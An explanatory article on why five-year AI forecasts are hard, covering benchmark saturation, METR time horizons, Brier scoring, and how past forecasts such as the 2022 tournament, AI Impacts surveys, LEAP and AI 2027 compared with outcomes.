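# Predicting the next five years of AI progress: why advances are hard to foresee, and which problems stay intractable

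## What a five-year AI forecast claims

An AI forecast estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date, how widely people will use them, and what will change as a result. Governments use these estimates when deciding how soon to regulate, companies when deciding how much computing power to buy, and researchers when choosing problems to work on. A five-year forecast made at the end of 2026 runs to the end of 2031.

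Most current forecasts concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in two broad stages. In pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If software can check the result, as with a sum that has a known answer or code that has to pass tests, the developer can repeat this loop an enormous number of times without a human judge. Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate steps before an answer, rely heavily on this second stage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the first of them to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. An agent is a model connected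 to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps on its own.

Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but developers struggle to use it when success can't be defined exactly or takes a long time to judge, as with the choice of a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found the same concentration in coding and mathematics when it looked for a speed-up in AI progress, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked automatically. A forecast about "AI" in general therefore combines areas that progress at different rates.

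### Five things a forecast can be about

"AI will do scientific research by 2031" could mean that a system passes a test of research skill, that laboratories rely on it daily, or that discoveries come faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, separates three targets: the existence of a capability, its deployment, and the start of wider social change. It mentions inputs such as computing as a possible fourth. It also helps to divide capability into test scores and ability in the ordinary sense, because the two can differ greatly.

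| Object of the forecast | A possible claim about 2031 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A company trains a model with 100 times today's largest amount of computing | Chip counts, power use, company accounts |
| Benchmark score | The best model scores 90% on a named test | The published result |
| Ability in general | AI can do a research engineer's job | Several kinds of evidence, and some argument |
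| Use in real work | Half of large software firms let agents change code without review | Surveys and usage records |
| Economic effect | Output per hour grows one percentage point faster | National statistics, then a dispute about causes |

Inputs are the easiest to observe, though companies keep many of the figures private. Sarma and colleagues point out that a given level of input does not determine the resulting capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became an audit, because the available records seldom linked a system's resources to its measured capability.

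"Ability in general" is the least precise of the five. Even "AI research at OpenAI" covers very different jobs. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

The delay between a technology's use and its economic effect can be very long or quite short. US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both examples and do not assume that AI will follow electricity's pattern. They also give two predictions that sound contradictory but could both come true: human-level AI by 2030, and no major effect on jobs until 2045.

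In surveys, the forecast date depends heavily on which milestone respondents are asked about. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the extra step of deployment, but they also list it among the effects of question wording, so the gap is poor evidence of how long deployment would take.

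### Benchmarks, the ECI and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so any single one is a poor measure for a five-year forecast.

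One remedy is to join many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the idea from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

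A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, which is why saturation hides progress. On a benchmark with α = 2, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 88%, a second to 98%, and a third to 99.8%. Equal gains in capability therefore raise the score by 38 points, then 10, then less than 2.

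The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results to score a model. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

A single index cannot capture all of a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested whether a single index is enough to predict scores on economically relevant benchmarks. The answer depended on the statistical method, with several factors predicting better than one under linear models but worse under decision trees.

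METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR chose length because agents seem to fail more from stringing many actions together than from lacking the skill for any one of them, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

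METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), success falls in a straight line against the logarithm of task length, with 50% at 0 and 80% at about 1.39. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.5. Its 80% horizon is then about 2.8 halvings below its 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. A time horizon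 is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate.

The horizon, which is often misread, measures the difficulty of a task rather than the agent's working time. The agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

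METR's older task set gave unreliable estimates for task lengths above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. Secondhand press accounts, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), report that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

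### Right about the benchmark, wrong about the work

A forecaster could extend METR's chart correctly and tell a research manager to expect agents that reliably handle tasks lasting most of a working day. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about agents on their own staff's work. Agents achieved 80% success on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, or about six and nine hours.

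Part of this gap arises because METR's human timings come from people new to the task, and an insider can be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, and the 16 minutes already include Naam's upward correction for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. The manager would have planned badly even if the benchmark forecast had been accurate.

The length of job an agent can be used for also depends on the success rate required. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A manager who can easily discard failures can use agents for jobs of a few hours, but one who needs four successes in five can use them only for jobs of a quarter of an hour.

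### How to score a probability

A forecast that something "may well happen" can't be proved wrong. Forecasters who want their accuracy measured therefore state a probability p for an event that will clearly either happen or not by a fixed date. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

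Because the error is squared, forecasters get their lowest expected score, which is the best one, by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

A score means little until there is something to compare it with, and two mechanical forecasts make a good minimum. "No change" assumes that the future looks like the present, so anything AI cannot do today gets a probability near zero. "The trend continues" extends the recent line and derives probabilities from the scatter around it. Take ten questions about whether AI will pass some threshold, of which six come true:

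- "No change", at 0% throughout, scores 0.60.
- An expert who answers 60% to all ten scores 0.24. The expert has the overall frequency exactly right and has said nothing about which six.
- A trend line that gives 80% to seven of them, including the six that come true, and 10% to the other three scores 0.09.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 stood at 2.65 in late 2025. A forecast of "no change" keeps the best model there, while the trend of 0.55 units a year reaches about 4.4 by October 2028. When they ran the same kind of extrapolation from September 2024, it came out slightly low because reasoning models arrived just then, but "no change" would have done worse. For a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, "no change" may well be the better forecast.

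Five-year forecasts yield few scores to learn from, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a central weakness of the field. The outcomes are also correlated, because one new training method or one long halt would move dozens of answers in the same direction. Fifty resolved questions may therefore provide only as much evidence as five independent ones.

### Four meanings of "intractable"

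People who call a problem intractable may mean any of four things, and each has a different prospect by 2031.

The problem may have been proven impossible to solve. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Better AI cannot change that, although a tool that answers for many programs and gives no answer for the rest can still be useful.

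A problem may take too much computation to solve in the worst case. The shortest round trip through 20 cities is one of about 6 × 10^16 candidates, and computer scientists know of no method that stays fast on every such problem as the number of cities grows. Yet existing software finds exact answers for many maps with thousands of cities, because real maps are rarely the worst case. Theoretical hardness is therefore a weak reason to predict that a practical task will remain unsolved.

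Some problems may have no known method, meaning that nobody can describe a procedure that would work if it were funded. Teaching a model good research judgement may be one of these problems. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. It is not known whether more training on checkable tasks would eventually carry over to such work, or when, if ever, a new idea would make that unnecessary.

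In other cases, the method is known but its use depends on further engineering, funding or regulation. For example, a diagnostic system may work in trials but lack a regulator's approval. Forecasters can then study budgets, construction schedules and legislation, which are at least partly public.

### Why five years is an awkward span

Five years covers many generations of models. Between September 2024 and April 2025, Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models gained four entries: o1-mini, o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Over five years, small differences in an assumed growth rate compound into large ones. Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time of METR's horizon may have shortened in 2024, from 7 months to 4. If the horizon starts at 40 hours, doubling every 7 months brings it to about 15,000 hours after five years, or seven to eight years of one person's full-time work.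 Doubling every 4 months brings it to 1.3 million hours, or around 650 years of that work. Few people would take the larger figure literally, but the calculation doesn't show when the extrapolation stops being credible.

Benchmarks also become obsolete during the forecast period. If a benchmark stays useful for two years, a question about today's tests will be settled within that time, and measuring progress over the remaining three years will require tests that nobody has written yet.

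Much else changes slowly enough to forecast from what is already visible. The owners of a large data centre usually start arranging land, permits, a power connection and chips years before it opens. Most of the senior researchers of 2031 already work in the field or are training for it, and the leading laboratories will probably include several of today's. But forecasts made this way can miss new companies and products. At the end of 2021, five years ago, Anthropic was less than a year old and ChatGPT did not exist.

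## How past forecasts turned out

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested video recognition, and the fourth tested recognition of images altered to fool the system.

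The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. A year later, Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that a model had already reached 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters had expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. Both results lay in the far tail of their probability distributions. The forecasters also underestimated progress on video, though by less, and overestimated progress on the altered images.

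Hypermind's software may have made the miss look worse, because on some questions it limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. Steinhardt could check this because he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without such a limit. Samotsvety had given roughly a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would be lower than the one a model actually reached in 2022.

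The timing of the MATH result was also a fluke. Google released the model responsible, Minerva, on the day the question closed, and the previous best score was about 7%. Had Google waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But scores would still have passed the forecast soon after a short delay, since the best score was 69.6% by June 2023.

Forecasts improved after the first surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt had listed specific ways researchers might raise the MATH score and could easily imagine a 14-point gain from them. The actual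 gain was 18 points by his count; he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. He stresses that two questions are very little evidence for judging a method.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same two benchmarks in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants did badly on the AI questions.

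| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least as high as the one that occurred, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many questions and average about 50%, rather than near 100%. If the three benchmarks were independent, such a forecaster would get three figures at or below 20.1% less than one time in a hundred, and three at or below 43.5% about one time in twelve. So the superforecasters' results look like a real error, while the experts' could be a moderate error or bad luck. The benchmarks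 are not independent, which weakens both conclusions. The Olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, so the Brier score applies. It was 0.95 for the superforecasters' probability and 0.84 for the experts', against 0.25 for someone who had answered 50%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their errors on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

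Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two mechanical baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is very hard to beat on those, though it would have been a very poor forecast for the four AI outcomes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median beat "no change", though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

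### Dates for human-level AI

The surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, are the longest-running series of forecasts by AI researchers. Respondents estimate the year by which there is a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence will exist, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the results of all four rounds, including the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026.

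| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

No one can score these forecasts yet, but the revisions are informative. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move the date earlier next year has a reason to move it now. The date moved earlier three times in a row, which suggests that researchers had been too slow to respond to the evidence. This is only weak support, though, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

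The respondents to the AI Impacts survey also changed, from about 700 people drawn from two publication venues in 2022 to 2,778 drawn from six in 2023. The 12-year shift in forecasts between those rounds therefore reflects both changed opinions and different respondents. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it took names from.

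The gap between the forecast dates for machines that can do every task and for the full automation of labour, 69 years in the 2023 survey, has also changed between surveys. It was 105 years in 2022, when the forecast for full automation was 2164, according to Sarma and colleagues, and 56 years in 2024, when the forecast was 2098. If wording accounts for part of the gap, it may also account for part of the change in either forecast over time.

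The Forecasting Research Institute began a better-designed series of surveys, known as LEAP, in 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other technologists, superforecasters and the general public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can measure changes of mind directly. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to the same question in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. They rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, and 11% lowered their forecast by more than that. This is a much smaller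 shift than the AI Impacts dates would suggest, although nine months is a short time and the question is vague.

In the same 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. The survey used a strict definition of AGI, under which a commercial system has to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Comparing these dates with AI Impacts' 2042 doesn't show which group is more hopeful, because they concern different achievements and the panel's date is conditional.

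The panel also disagrees more than the medians show. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the first results on his blog, reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. *Introducing LEAP* reports as a headline result that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader of that announcement argued that the institute had probably misreported the answers, so the 23% deserves less weight than the simpler forecasts of test scores.

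### Better results on benchmarks, worse on revenue

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish, with half of them expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

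| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
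| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath have two starting levels because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open.

The forecasts did well on the benchmarks. Predicting "no change" would have been less accurate on all five, even measured from the higher starting levels, and more accurate only on public concern. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark, and the average was 81%, very close to the 80% that good calibration requires. For revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

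The nearly perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. Forecasts made before the o3 announcement were around 30% too low, while those made afterwards were about 10% too high. OpenAI also measured the 24% score itself, and Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

Participants' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since revenue at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. But many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold. Participants took rapid AI progress more seriously than almost anyone, yet they still expected far too little spending on AI. But they overestimated how many Americans would come to see technology as the country's main problem.

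The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. On average, participants put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. On weapons, many participants reasoned correctly that AI would struggle to invent novel threats, but they missed that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

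Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. A person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think they have little to do with human-level AI, so accurate benchmark forecasts are weak support for that person's beliefs about human-level AI.

### Two scores for one test, and two sets of one benchmark

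LEAP's late-2025 survey asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That figure is one model's score, while *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Benjamin Todd is a LEAP panellist, and his article scores his own forecasts alongside other people's.

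The hard set contained only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%. Todd's 53% would correspond to eight, so the two figures may differ by only three problems. They may also come from different models or different quarters, since the organisers keep replacing the problems. Either way, the experts' forecast of 14% was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, five successes are compatible with an underlying success rate of about 12% to 62%, which includes both the experts' forecast and Todd's figure. One reader of the institute's article noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore improved less on what earlier models could do collectively than on what any one of them could do.

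FrontierMath scores can be confused for a different reason, which is that the benchmark has two sets of problems. In the main set, about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Epoch AI reports the harder set, Tier 4, separately, so scores on the two sets should not be combined into one trend. The AI Digest forecast of 40% and result of 40.7% are for the main set. Todd's figures appear to be too, since his number for the end of 2025 matches. In August 2025 he had forecast 32% for the end of *2026* and 97% for 2030. The best score was 94% by September 2026.

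The difficulty labels within the main set were also a poor guide to progress. The analyst who wrote up the AI Digest results for Epoch AI had expected models to solve most graduate-level problems soon, and so thought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was reasonable. That was far too high. Human difficulty labels don't neatly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the final answer from an informal argument without the full reasoning.

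Forecasts of METR's time horizon have become outdated even faster. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the survey's launch. Within three weeks, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what the panel had forecast for eight months ahead.

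### Ambitious forecasts and company leaders

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. Its many dated, numerical predictions make it unusually easy to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario. Their later estimate, with data to July 2026, was about 75%.

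The overall figure of 65% covers a wide spread of results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging the same data over individual predictions gives 75%.

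*AI 2027* follows the course of events its team thought most likely. Their median dates were later, because events can fall much further behind schedule than they can run ahead of it, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't necessarily mean the team was too optimistic. Even so, Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

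Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, also set herself clear tests. In January 2026 she named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. Those probabilities imply five successes on average. She reviewed the tasks in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably completed a third, writing a simple visual novel. It had arguably completed one of the harder tasks, producing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science, although people disputed whether AI could write the paper in addition to finding the proof.

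Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. There had been three or four successes by August, and five were expected by December. That is faster than an even pace but easily consistent with her probabilities. No AI had yet organised a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could organise a child's birthday party. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier than average for AI.

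Company leaders have tended to err the other way. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they predicted human-level AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029, much earlier than the LEAP panel did. Todd thinks they were the main group to have been too optimistic over the past 18 months, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18. That correction is useful for short forecasts. For a prediction five years ahead, the same factor would give a range of five to 15 years, but nobody has shown that it holds over that span.

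Of the formal forecasts Todd made for LEAP, three had outcomes within his stated ranges and two were much too low. He thinks other forecasters expected too little. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054. OpenAI claims that AI did so in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the proof.

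Part of his explanation is that people misread percentages. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when it is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. He is right about this on the log-odds scale, where the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, the rise from 10% to 12% is 0.20, and the rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81.

Todd's title overstates the evidence. The AI Digest participants' benchmark forecasts were well calibrated overall, though too high on SWE-bench Verified, and Todd says that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He also chose which of his own forecasts to discuss. That doesn't make his numbers wrong, but the formal LEAP forecasts deserve more weight than his reading of what he meant in an earlier article.

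### A five-year forecast, claim by claim

Nearly all the forecasts above looked one to three years ahead. The best-known exception is "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, has since reviewed the essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) sorts the essay's claims into hits and misses, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds two more, with dates.

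| Claim from 2021 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents | They did, in that order | Right |
| By 2023, AI revenue can pay for training runs costing over $100 million | It could | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 calculations | About that | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Broadly true | Right, but loosely worded |
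| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Both happened | Right |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025 | Late 2022 | Right event, about three years late |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Late 2022 | Right event, over a year late |
| AI propaganda surges | Some appeared, much less than he feared | Mostly wrong |
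| AI persuasion shifts people's political views | Kokotajlo says he was probably wrong | Wrong |
| The internet splits into separate ideological versions | It did not | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Not in the way he predicted | Wrong |

Forecasts about technology were clearly more accurate than those about politics and culture. Nardo thinks this is because good forecasters such as Kokotajlo took steady trends in computing and capability seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, and no similar trend exists for elections or public opinion. *AI 2027* has the same weakness. It predicted that China would centralise its AI companies and computing by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The export controls are a partial exception, since Kokotajlo foresaw them but expected them later than they came.

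The prediction about computing is the most impressive, because it gives a number for three years ahead and is hard to grade generously. The sequence from chatbots to agents was also far from obvious in 2021, and a forecast of "no change" would have missed it. Most of the other claims are less specific, and because the essay contains no probabilities, nobody can compute a Brier score for it. There is also selection bias, since people are still discussing the essay in 2026 because so much of it came true. Other writers made predictions in 2021 too, and without a list of their failures it is hard to say how much of Kokotajlo's success was skill. His second attempt, *AI 2027*, is better evidence of that, because people knew about it before anyone could tell how it would turn out.

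### How much weight the scores can bear

Largely the same advances in language models produced all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, so together they provide less evidence than four independent outcomes would. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n outcomes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, which is a guess, the four outcomes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The AI Digest benchmarks have the same problem, since models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

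The choice of questions also biases the results. Researchers build new benchmarks around tasks that current models do badly on, and they prefer tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train on. Forecasts of progress on these benchmarks will often be too low, for reasons that don't apply to messier work. Public promises about driverless cars and the replacement of radiologists came much too early, but they rarely gave a probability and a date, so they hardly appear in the studies that score forecasts.

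Raising every forecast about AI would be a mistake. It would have improved the forecasts for MATH in 2022 and revenue in 2025, but worsened the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. In Steinhardt's contest, it would also have increased the error on altered images, a test of how reliably a system holds up against someone trying to fool it.

Identifying the forecasters who have been most accurate so far may not help much over longer periods either. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

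## Extending a trend, and when its slope changes

The simplest forecast takes a line that has held for some years and continues it. METR's time horizon has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, so its line has the form

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is today's horizon, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. The exponent t/d is the number of doublings. Over five years, a small disagreement about d changes that number enough to make the forecasts incomparable.

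| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Horizon grows by a factor of | Time until it is 50 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.6 | 380 | 40 months |
| 4 months | 15 | 33,000 | 23 months |
| 89 days | 20.5 | 1.5 million | 17 months |

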